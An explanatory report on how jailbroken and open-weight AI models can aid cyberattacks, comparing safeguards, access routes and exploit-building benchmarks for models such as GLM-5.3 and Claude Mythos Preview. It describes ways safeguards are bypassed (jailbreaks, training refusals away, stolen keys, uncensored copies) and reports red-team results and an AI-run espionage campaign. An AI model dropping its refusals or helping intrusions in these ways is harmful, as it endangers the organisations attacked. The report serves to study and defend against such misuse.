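# What jailbroken and unrestricted AI models can do for cyberattackers and other malicious users, and what limits them

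## What is an unrestricted AI model, and what are the steps of a cyberattack?

An unrestricted AI model is one that will help with harmful requests, because someone has bypassed or removed its safeguards or because its maker released it without effective ones. Most are large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and computer code and can then write both. Attackers want them for the same skills that other users do. A model that can repair a company's software can also search it for flaws, and one that can write a convincing business letter can also write a convincing fraudulent one. Makers of the leading models therefore train them to refuse requests for malicious software, fraud and weapons, and add other safeguards around them, but these measures sometimes fail.

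An attacker who has such a model still has much to do to carry out an attack. Attacking a company takes many steps, and some, such as collecting a ransom without getting caught, have little to do with writing code.

### Safeguards, and how a model loses them

A hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Every request passes through those computers, which gives the provider several chances to stop misuse. "Safeguards" here means everything the provider does to stop misuse.

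Developers build the first safeguards into the model itself. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and they then train the model to refuse harmful requests, partly by using known tricks in the training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. It gets past the training, but the provider usually runs other safeguard programs outside the model. *Behold Mythos!* describes how separate classifiers in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 check each request and flag those that touch on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some other subjects. The system then either refuses the request or passes it to an older, less capable model, and tells the user so.

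Providers also monitor account behaviour over time and close the accounts that attackers use. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this, as well as a verification programme that lets defenders continue work that looks much like an attack.

Engineers call this layering "defence-in-depth", and they use it because no single layer is reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, found that the success rate of attempts to bypass safeguards had been falling but remained relatively high.

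An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and alter outside its maker's control. These files contain the model's "weights", the numbers it learns in training that determine its answers. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a user can switch off any screening program that came with the download. Refusals are harder to remove because they are in the weights, but a user can train the model further until they disappear, and people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. The paper adds that the maker can neither repair nor recall the copies in circulation, and that technical protections can at best make tampering harder.

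Excluding dangerous knowledge from the training data is a more robust safeguard, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), because it leaves less for anyone to unlock. This approach probably suits biology better than hacking, because a model trained without information about software flaws would write poor code.

People use "unrestricted" loosely for situations that differ a good deal in practice:

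- **A jailbroken hosted model** is still on the provider's computers. The attacker may have the use of a very strong model, but the provider can notice, block the trick and close the account.
- **An open-weight model without refusals** belongs, for practical purposes, to whoever downloaded it. Nobody screens the requests and nobody can withdraw access. Some need no alteration: the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, allowed help with developing attack code.
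- **A model with safeguards reduced on purpose** is one that its maker has opened up for testers or approved users. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies. OpenAI likewise keeps unrestricted access to its cyber models for vetted researchers and partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported.

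Evaluators often test closed models with the safeguards off, as in the comparison that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Such tests measure what the model can do, but an ordinary customer, criminal or not, may get much less out of the public version.

### An intrusion, step by step

Suppose a criminal group picks on Marrowby Freight, an invented haulage company with 300 employees.

The group begins with reconnaissance. It reads the company's website, its employees' public profiles, and job advertisements that mention the software it uses, and checks which of the company's computers can be reached from the internet.

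The next step is first entry. The group can get in by deceiving people. For example, a clerk receives a message that seems to come from a customer and types a password into a false page. The group can also use a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what it should not. This requires an exploit, which is working code that takes advantage of the flaw. A vulnerability that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix is called a zero-day. Most attackers do not need one. They can use the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming publicly visible and users receiving it, when anyone can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Marrowby, with two people in its IT department, may take weeks to install a fix.

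The group now controls one dispatcher's computer, which is of little use on its own. It next tries to gain administrator privileges, which would let it install programs and read other people's files. Then it moves from that computer to others on the same network, which is called lateral movement, looking for the payroll, the customer contracts and above all the backups. These steps are slow and uncertain when people do them by hand, because every network is different and a mistake can set off an alarm.

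The next step is theft or damage. The group copies the contracts and then scrambles the company's files so that Marrowby cannot dispatch any lorries, which makes this a ransomware attack. The last step is getting paid. The group has to persuade the managers that it can restore the files, agree on a sum, receive it and turn it into money it can spend. A spy working for a government would skip the ransom and try to stay unnoticed for as long as possible.

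MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps the standard catalogue of such moves, called ATT&CK. In its vocabulary a tactic is the attacker's goal at a given moment, the "why" of an action, and a technique is a particular way of reaching that goal. The current list has 15 tactics, which fit the Marrowby case roughly like this:

| Step at Marrowby | MITRE's tactics |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and preparation | Reconnaissance; Resource Development |
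| First entry | Initial Access; Execution; Persistence |
| Gaining privileges | Privilege Escalation; Credential Access |
| Moving through the network | Discovery; Lateral Movement |
| Theft or damage | Collection; Exfiltration; Impact |
| Throughout | Command and Control; Stealth; Defense Impairment |
| Payment | No tactic for laundering the money |

Security teams use the catalogue to describe different attacks in the same terms, and researchers now use it to record what attackers ask AI models to do. Guru and colleagues, who worked with an earlier version that had 14 tactics, point out that it has no entry for a model that links the steps together and chooses what to do next. An attack that a person ran by hand can therefore look the same in the catalogue as one that software mostly ran.

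### Kinds of help

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the tools they had before. A beginner who gets a working program from a model gains little if they could have found the same program with a search engine in ten minutes. Uplift also depends on the user's expertise, since an answer that greatly improves a beginner's chances may contain nothing new to an expert.

Autonomy is how much a model does without a person. An agent is a model that uses tools and works through many steps towards a goal without being told each one. An agent framework is the software that gives one or more models their tools, memory and division of labour. A chatbot can suggest a command to the group attacking Marrowby, but an agent can also run the command, read the result and choose the next one.

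A model can also help attackers work faster and hit more targets. A skilled group that learns nothing from a model may still use it to attack fifty haulage companies in the time it used to spend on one. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had so far mostly accelerated or enlarged existing kinds of attack rather than created new ones.

Uplift and autonomy can vary independently. A beginner can get a lot of uplift from a model with no autonomy by asking it one question after another. An agent that breaks into a test network unaided has shown autonomy, but its owner may have needed years of experience to set it up.

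### Kinds of evidence

Most published figures come from tests of models. Some tests set narrow tasks, such as finding a known flaw in a piece of software or solving a puzzle from a hacking competition. Others put an agent into a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. Tests are repeatable and give clear scores, but a model that scores well in one setting may do poorly in another. According to Bengio and colleagues, success at finding flaws in source code does not reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker cannot see, and most tests measure isolated skills rather than a whole attack. They cite an AI system that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level competition, but solved nothing in the professional-level PlaidCTF. Models have improved a great deal since then, but it is still hard to predict from results in one setting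 how a model will perform in another.

Test scores can also overstate or understate a model's ability. A model may have seen the test questions in training, which inflates its score. Testers may also fail to elicit everything a model can do. Outsiders reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found, by building better software around them.

Trials with people come closer to measuring uplift. Researchers give one group a model and another only the internet, then compare how well they do the same task. These "uplift studies" are best known from research on biological weapons. There, the law bars researchers from setting the real task, so they often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues note that several earlier trials had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and that the results went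 out of date as models improved. Trials also cannot measure how many people would want to attempt the crime.

Records of real misuse show what attackers do when they have something to gain. These records come from AI providers, security companies and victims, each of whom sees only part of the misuse. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these accounts from a larger set because they had enough detail on them, so the sample is not representative even of people who misuse Claude. The accounts show what people asked for, but much less often whether an attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues say that their risk score does not predict success.

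Incident counts have a different weakness. If recorded attacks increase, the cause may be AI, better detection or something unrelated. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machine also leaves no trace with any AI provider, so records are thinnest for the models that nobody can supervise.

### From criminal chatbots to open-weight hacking models

Users began trading jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By the middle of 2023, criminal sellers were advertising chatbots as free of the usual restrictions, the best known being WormGPT. Models of that time could write decent fraudulent emails and short pieces of code, but a person had to do everything else.

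Attackers used AI more widely in 2024, mainly to deceive people. State-linked groups also used models to study published vulnerabilities and help write code for their tools. Usable AI agents arrived in 2025. That November, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which its model did an estimated 80–90% of the work and people made the important decisions.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported that the company said the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. In June it released Fable 5, a model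 of the same class for general use, with the classifiers described above in place.

The head start was short. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, less than five months after the Mythos announcement (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

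Z.ai and its competitor Anthropic disagree about how well protected the model was. Z.ai told the reporters Baptista and Chen that it had added screening, monitoring and training to reject malicious tasks, and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Writing for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) called it a release "without meaningful safeguards" in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Users who download the model can remove any safeguards Z.ai put in. The strongest models are still closed. In October, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), closed models held the top eight places on one widely used ranking of general ability, with open models a few months behind.

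## How do attackers get a model that will help them, and how far do safeguards stop them?

Attackers get their models in four main ways. Some open accounts with hosted models such as Claude and ChatGPT under false pretences, and others use stolen or resold access to the same models. Attackers can also buy chatbots that criminals sell under their own brands, or download open-weight models, which are available to anyone. They can bypass safeguards on hosted models and remove them from downloaded ones, but the routes differ a good deal in how strong the model is and in who can see what the attacker does with it.

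### Routes to a model

The simplest route is to open an account and pose as an ordinary customer. A member of the group that targeted Marrowby Freight could sign up under a false name and pay the monthly fee. Much of what the group wants at first would look innocent, because Marrowby's own IT department might also ask a model to explain a published software flaw or write a program that lists the computers on a network. The provider has to judge the user's intent from the wording of the request, the other requests around it and the account's history.

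Other attackers use someone else's account. Companies that build on a hosted model usually pay by usage and identify themselves to the provider with a secret key. A thief who finds the key can use the model at the company's expense or sell the access. Buyers get a strong model that isn't linked to their names, and the provider sees what looks like an established business customer. This access tends not to last, because the company eventually notices the charges on its bill. The safeguards also remain in place, because a stolen key gives access to the same model, with the same training to refuse harmful requests.

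The criminal-branded services that began with WormGPT mainly sell convenience. Training a strong model costs far more than such a business could earn, so the seller normally puts a new name on somebody else's model, either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without refusals. The service can be no better than the model underneath, and if that model is hosted, the service stops working when the provider finds the seller's accounts. The buyer also has to trust a criminal with their money and a written record of the planned crime.

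An attacker with an open-weight model does not depend on a provider or seller, but the model has to run somewhere. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post by a writer who usually argues for running models on one's own machine, GLM-5.3's weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware. An attacker can rent that hardware. The rental company then has a record of the customer and the payment, though it does not normally monitor what its customers' programs do. An attacker can also pay a company that hosts open-weight models, and that company can choose to screen requests.

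Once a model's weights are public, nobody can ensure that such screening covers every use of it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The remaining safeguard is mostly the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

### How well GLM-5.3's safeguards held

Anthropic's researchers measured how well that training works in GLM-5.3, a strong open-weight model. The model refuses direct requests to attack a critical system, and in its released form it refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, according to Vonk's account of the study. The researchers then tried three ways of getting past the refusals, 50 times per variant, in a simulation where the model could do no damage. GLM-5.3 went along with the attack in 64%, 92% and 100% of cases. Fasano and colleagues call the techniques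 simple and report that none of these attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

An ordinary customer could try only one of the three approaches on Claude, the one that worked on GLM-5.3 64% of the time, and Claude refused. The other two need control over the model that Anthropic does not give its customers. Claude's result therefore partly reflects better refusals and partly Anthropic's decision to keep the weights on its own computers. This distinction hardly matters for Marrowby, because the attacker fails either way. It matters more to a company that wants to publish weights responsibly, because better training might lower the 64% success rate but would probably do little about the 100% rate.

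The percentages also count how often the model agreed to take part. They do not measure how many of the attacks would have worked.

As Vonk points out, Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and the study ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk thinks Anthropic's concern can be both genuine and convenient. Vonk also notes that Anthropic doesn't mention that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to finish its safety work. Z.ai may well have built in real refusals during that time, but they proved removable, and modified versions were online within days of the release.

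CAISI, a government body with no model to sell, published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic's. Vonk reports that CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but placed it about four months behind the best American models on a combined measure. The gap looks wider in CAISI's exploit scores than in Anthropic's, which Vonk attributes to how the two scored attempts. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic scored every attempt and counted only complete exploits. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American score on each test, while Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which was five months old by then. Both tested the American models with their safeguards off.

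CAISI's tests of other Chinese models give more direct evidence about safeguards. GLM-5.2, the predecessor, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. But it seemed to resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, better than other Chinese open-weight models did. When CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. AISI got similar results with GLM-5.2 and with V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but this barely slowed the testers.

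The exact figures for GLM-5.3 come from Anthropic's own tests, but two government bodies found the same general weakness in similar models.

### Altered copies in circulation

An attacker does not need to know how to alter a model, because other people publish altered copies. The news site Transformer reported on 11 November 2026 that Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, had over 6,500 models tagged as "uncensored" in July. Hugging Face evidently has no blanket ban on such models.

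There are far fewer than 6,500 distinct models, because uploaders choose the tags themselves and one original model can appear many times in different sizes and file formats. Many people want these models for reasons unrelated to crime, such as writing violent or sexual fiction, studying safety, or avoiding a chatbot that refuses harmless questions. Most of the models are probably too small or too old to be much use in a serious intrusion. Still, the count shows that refusals are not much of an obstacle to an attacker who can make do with a weaker model.

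A stricter policy on the platform would make these copies harder to find but would not affect the ones that people have already downloaded.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If refusals offer so little protection once the weights are public, much of what attackers can do depends on how capable the published models are. Researchers usually express the gap between these and closed models in months. They take a leading open-weight model, find the closed model that performed about as well, and count the time between the two releases.

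Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models' performance on cyber tasks using its Cyber ECI. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on that measure, scores where the best closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that this was the gap in late October.

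ECI stands for Epoch Capabilities Index. It deals with a common difficulty in comparing models, which is that they have not all taken the same tests. Easy tests also stop separating the strong models, and hard ones give every weak model a zero. The index estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test from all the scores at once. In its general form, it expects a model to score

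σ(α(C − D))

on a test, where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and α sets how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test should score one half. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit the published results, and C, after rescaling, is the model's score on the index. Two models can then be compared even if they share no test, as long as enough other models connect the tests they took.

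For the cyber version, Epoch AI used a modified form of this method to combine about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Most of them measure how well a model builds exploits. The 6 to 7 months therefore mainly measure the lag in building exploits, and are weaker evidence about the other steps of an attack, such as moving through Marrowby's network or deceiving its dispatcher.

AISI got its figure of 4 to 7 months by running the models itself on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, from problems that a data analyst with no security background could solve to problems that need ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at every level as the best closed models from four months before. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months before.

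AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the leaders. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may have lost its way in a long task. It also says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

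In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. It has since narrowed, but the estimate for 2026 comes from only two models, so a single good or bad release could move it by months.

All these estimates, including CAISI's four months, fall between four and seven months, though the three groups used different tests and some different models. The lag in general ability seems to be at the short end of that range or below it. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index from January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the newest Kimi model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. A new open-weight model with impressive general ability may therefore not be equally impressive at hacking.

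A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in skill. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend. A six-month lag may matter much more after such a jump than after six months of slow progress. AISI warned in July that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump. GLM-5.3 came out in August and nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests, so at least part of the jump reached an open-weight model in under five months.

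Attackers can save money by using open-weight models. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A cyber-range run of 100 million tokens cost AISI roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same run would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, both open-weight models. AISI also compared costs on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI bought access to the open-weight models from companies other than their developers, so an attacker's costs may differ.

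### What criminals choose

Research on criminal forums from early 2026 found that attackers still preferred commercial models to ones they ran themselves, even though no provider supervises a self-run model. Most criminals want a tool they can use immediately, and commercial models were stronger and needed no expensive hardware or technical upkeep. Attackers who were banned could also open another account.

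Models released since then might change their minds. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent and cost roughly half as much to run. The article also reported that people on Russian-language forums were discussing using it for hacking. GLM-5.3, which is better at building exploits, followed two months later.

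Saxe, a security researcher, thinks even the June model was capable enough to matter. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminals divide up their work. Some break into networks and sell the access, others move the money, and others trade in tools, so no single task holds all of them back. A model that can find rare and difficult flaws would therefore change less than one that helps a little with everything. Saxe expects attackers to manage teams of agents through the stages of an intrusion, much as programmers now manage coding agents, using private machines that no AI company can monitor.

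This is a forecast, though a plausible one. Forum posts show that criminals are interested, but people talk about many tools they never use, and the most capable groups have little reason to discuss their methods where researchers can read them. The early-2026 finding predates both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so it is weak evidence about December. Since then, strength and price have become weaker reasons to prefer a hosted model. Running a model that needs data-centre hardware is still difficult, although an attacker willing to use a hosting company can avoid most of that difficulty. Some attackers have probably moved, but there is no good measure of how many.

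### Blocking, bans and verified access

Providers of hosted models act when a request arrives, when an account's behaviour looks suspicious, and before anyone gets access to the most sensitive abilities.

The quickest safeguard is to block individual requests, as the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 do. This is difficult mainly because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai says it designed the protections on GLM-5.3 to tell harmful activity from fixing bugs, teaching cybersecurity and authorised testing. In practice no filter can do this reliably from the text alone, because an authorised test of Marrowby's network and a real attack on it may involve the same commands. Making a filter stricter therefore stops more attackers but also hinders the people who protect networks.

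Anthropic's tests suggest that its filters and training together withstand simple techniques. The tests are less informative about a patient, skilled attacker, who would try more than a few standard tricks.

Bans work more slowly but draw on more information. A request that looks harmless on its own may look suspicious when it follows two hundred others about the same company. By the time of the ban, the attacker may already have useful answers, and can return under another name or with a stolen key. The ban still delays the attacker, who, if in the middle of an intrusion, may lose an agent that has gathered detailed information about the network. The provider also keeps a record of what the user did, without which Anthropic could not have done its study of banned accounts.

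Verified access lets a provider relax safeguards for a security team that has proved its identity and purpose, which filters cannot check. Anthropic and OpenAI do this with their strongest cyber models. The provider can then keep strict filters for the public without blocking defenders' work. However, the approach is only as good as the checks, and an attacker who steals an approved user's login gets a model with fewer safeguards than the public version.

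It also leaves out the many small companies and volunteer software projects that have no security team to put forward, though attackers target them too. Z.ai made this point as part of its case for GLM-5.3.

Yet Z.ai also set up an access programme for GLM-5.3. According to Axios, it first gave the model to selected security partners in controlled environments. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai reserved sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. An access programme for an open-weight model can give defenders a head start only until the developer publishes the weights, which Z.ai did after two weeks.

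### Do safeguards only push attackers to open-weight models?

Suppose Anthropic closes the account of the group attacking Marrowby, and the next day the group rents hardware and carries on with an open-weight model. The safeguards would then have done little except inconvenience honest users. Critics of strict safeguards can point to the low prices that AISI found, the thousands of altered models in circulation and GLM-5.3 itself. Even the closed companies' own warnings support this case. After GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would likely ["significantly accelerate the threat landscape"](S13).

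*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which quotes the remark, comes from a newsletter with no model to sell, but Brockman speaks for another of Z.ai's competitors. If the warning is right, attackers who lose a hosted account can turn to another model.

How much attackers lose by switching to an open-weight model depends on the task. If both kinds of model do the task reliably, as with writing a convincing email or a routine program, an attacker who switches gives up very little and may save money. Safeguards on hosted models therefore don't keep that sort of help from anyone determined to get it. Safeguards matter much more for tasks at the edge of what models can do, because the open-weight model may fail where the newest closed one would succeed. By the estimates above, the attacker has to wait about four to seven months for an open-weight equivalent. In that time Marrowby can install its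 fixes, and the makers of its software can use the stronger model to look for flaws first. AISI also describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

The forum research also counts against the objection, at least for early 2026. Attackers could already download open-weight models then, but many kept using commercial ones. As long as they do, they face filters and bans and leave records that investigators can use.

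Those records become less complete as attackers move to models they run themselves. A provider that blocks misuse well may see fewer malicious accounts because some attackers have given up, or because they now run GLM-5.3 on rented machines. The provider cannot tell which from its own figures.

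## How well can AI models find software flaws and turn them into working exploits?

The strongest AI models can now find software flaws and turn them into working exploits with little human help, but their success rate varies greatly between programs. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could build complicated exploits from start to finish on its own. By September its researchers had found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, did so almost as often. Epoch AI then used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six successive releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, but failed against Google Chrome after spending about $100,000.

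### From a flaw to an exploit

Suppose the group attacking Marrowby Freight wants to get in through the dispatcher's web browser. The group first has to find a flaw in the browser's millions of lines of code. A model can read the code and point to places that look wrong, but many of them will be harmless because another part of the program stops the dangerous case from arising.

The group then has to trigger the flaw by producing an input, such as a web page, that makes the browser malfunction. A crash shows that the flaw is real, but it only closes the dispatcher's browser and doesn't get the group into Marrowby.

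An exploit has to keep the browser running and make it do something the group has chosen, such as handing over a file. Browser makers assume that some flaws will remain, so they add several layers of protection, which the exploit has to get past one after another. If an exploit has five steps and a model gets each one right four times in five, it completes all five only about one time in three. The finished exploit also has to work on the dispatcher's computer, not just on the machine where the group built it.

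Tests of finding flaws are the hardest to score because someone has to check what the model reports. The paper that introduced CyberGym, a widely used security benchmark, describes 759 crashes, from which people confirmed nine previously unknown flaws.

Triggering a flaw is much easier to score, because a computer can run the model's input and record whether the program fails. CyberGym's main score uses this kind of test. The model gets a description of a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it, so a high score doesn't show that the model could have found the flaw by itself.

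Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created ExploitBench to measure how far a model gets towards a working exploit. According to Epoch AI, the model works on 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Chrome's developers have fixed all 41, so the test uses versions that still contain them, with the normal protections switched on. The score rises as the model reaches the faulty code, causes a crash, gains partial control and finally achieves "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker run any code they like.

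Quantum Zeitgeist's *Mythos Preview Surpasses SCONE-bench Results in Smart Contract Exploitation* reports that a program checks for 16 separate abilities along the way, and that the top level amounts to complete control of a browser tab. That is a serious breach, but an attacker may still need to escape the tab to reach the rest of the computer. Bugcrowd, a security company that helped make the test, says the makers chose V8 because much other software uses it and its layered defences are typical of difficult, valuable targets.

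On ExploitBench, every language model Anthropic tried could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards exploiting them inside V8's protections.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Early in 2026, models were still much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Digital Watch's *Anthropic and Mozilla collaborate to uncover critical Firefox vulnerabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 new flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Fourteen were high-severity, equal to nearly a fifth of the high-severity flaws that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, fixed in all of 2025. Opus 4.6 could build only primitive exploits, which worked only in controlled environments. This gap favoured defenders, who can fix a flaw without knowing how to exploit it.

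Mythos Preview took away much of that advantage. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that even people without security expertise had got working exploits from the model overnight. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) explained that what had worried Anthropic most in its internal tests was the model's ability both to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and to combine them into a complete attack.

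Those first results came from Anthropic's own searches of real software, so they were hard to compare with results from other companies' models. ExploitBench allowed a direct comparison. Mythos Preview scored an average of 9.90 points out of 16 and reached the top level on 21 of the 41 flaws, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5.51 and reached the top level on two. No other model reached it on any flaw. In these runs a person gave the models occasional hints. Without hints, Mythos Preview's score fell slightly to 9.55 and GPT-5.5's fell to 4.30. Mythos Preview was also very expensive to run.

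Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits on newer and harder tests, including ExploitBench. Some observers had doubted that it was such a big advance, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on several older tests. Epoch AI found that both models were close to the maximum score on those older tests, so the tests couldn't show a difference between them.

The software flaws in ExploitBench are public, so a model may have read about them in training. Results on new flaws are better evidence in that respect, and many such results now exist. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Most of these probably never became exploits.

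Later closed models are stronger still. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. The company sent them to Mozilla with suggested fixes, and Mozilla has begun to release updates, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). OpenAI said the model also reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use, and built working exploits for 948 of them (55%). That percentage excludes flaws the model did not manage to trigger.

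The Linux exploits raise an attacker's privileges on a computer the attacker can already use. They would have helped the group at Marrowby only after it had taken control of the dispatcher's machine.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber its "Critical" rating for hacking ability, one level above the "High" rating of GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify as Critical by finding flaws and building working zero-day exploits in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. A year earlier, models had struggled to exploit flaws that people had already found and described.

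### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

Attackers cannot simply download Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Cyber, so the results for GLM-5.3 are a better guide to what an attacker can use without supervision. Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in isolated environments, using targets that existed only for the test. The table shows their figures and CAISI's, both as reported by Vonk, alongside Z.ai's, as reported by Baptista and Chen.

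| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Binary exploitation, 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
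| Z.ai | CyberGym | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | Timed exploit building, two hours | 105 tasks | Mythos 5: 181 tasks |
| Z.ai | Timed exploit building, six hours | 130 tasks | Mythos 5: 247 tasks |

In Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. In a second test, models had to take full control of what an open-source program did next. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on both tests are small enough to be chance. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on the second test, and Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. GLM-5.3's four successes on that test would be weak evidence by themselves, but its ExploitBench result supports the conclusion.

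CAISI's ExploitBench score of 61.1% is far above Anthropic's 12% mainly because CAISI gave credit for partial exploits. A model that nearly completed an exploit for every flaw would score well under CAISI's method and zero under Anthropic's. Anthropic's score is closer to what matters in practice because an attacker can't do much with an incomplete exploit. CAISI's score is more useful for judging how close the model came when it failed, and so what a slightly better model might do.

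The two sets of results are more consistent than they seem. Mythos Preview's average of 9.90 out of 16 in the first ExploitBench comparison is 62% of the available points, about the same as GLM-5.3's score in CAISI's test. The test conditions differed, but the similar scores fit Anthropic's finding that the two models are roughly equal. CAISI's comparison also shows that the best American model had moved well beyond both by September. That model scored 100%, so ExploitBench, scored in this way, can no longer distinguish between the strongest closed models, although ExploitGym, another test of exploit building, still can.

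Z.ai's own figures show the same weakness. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at triggering known flaws but fell well behind at exploiting them. Between the second and sixth hours, GLM-5.3 finished another 25 tasks and Mythos 5 another 66, so an attacker can't make up the whole difference by running GLM-5.3 for longer.

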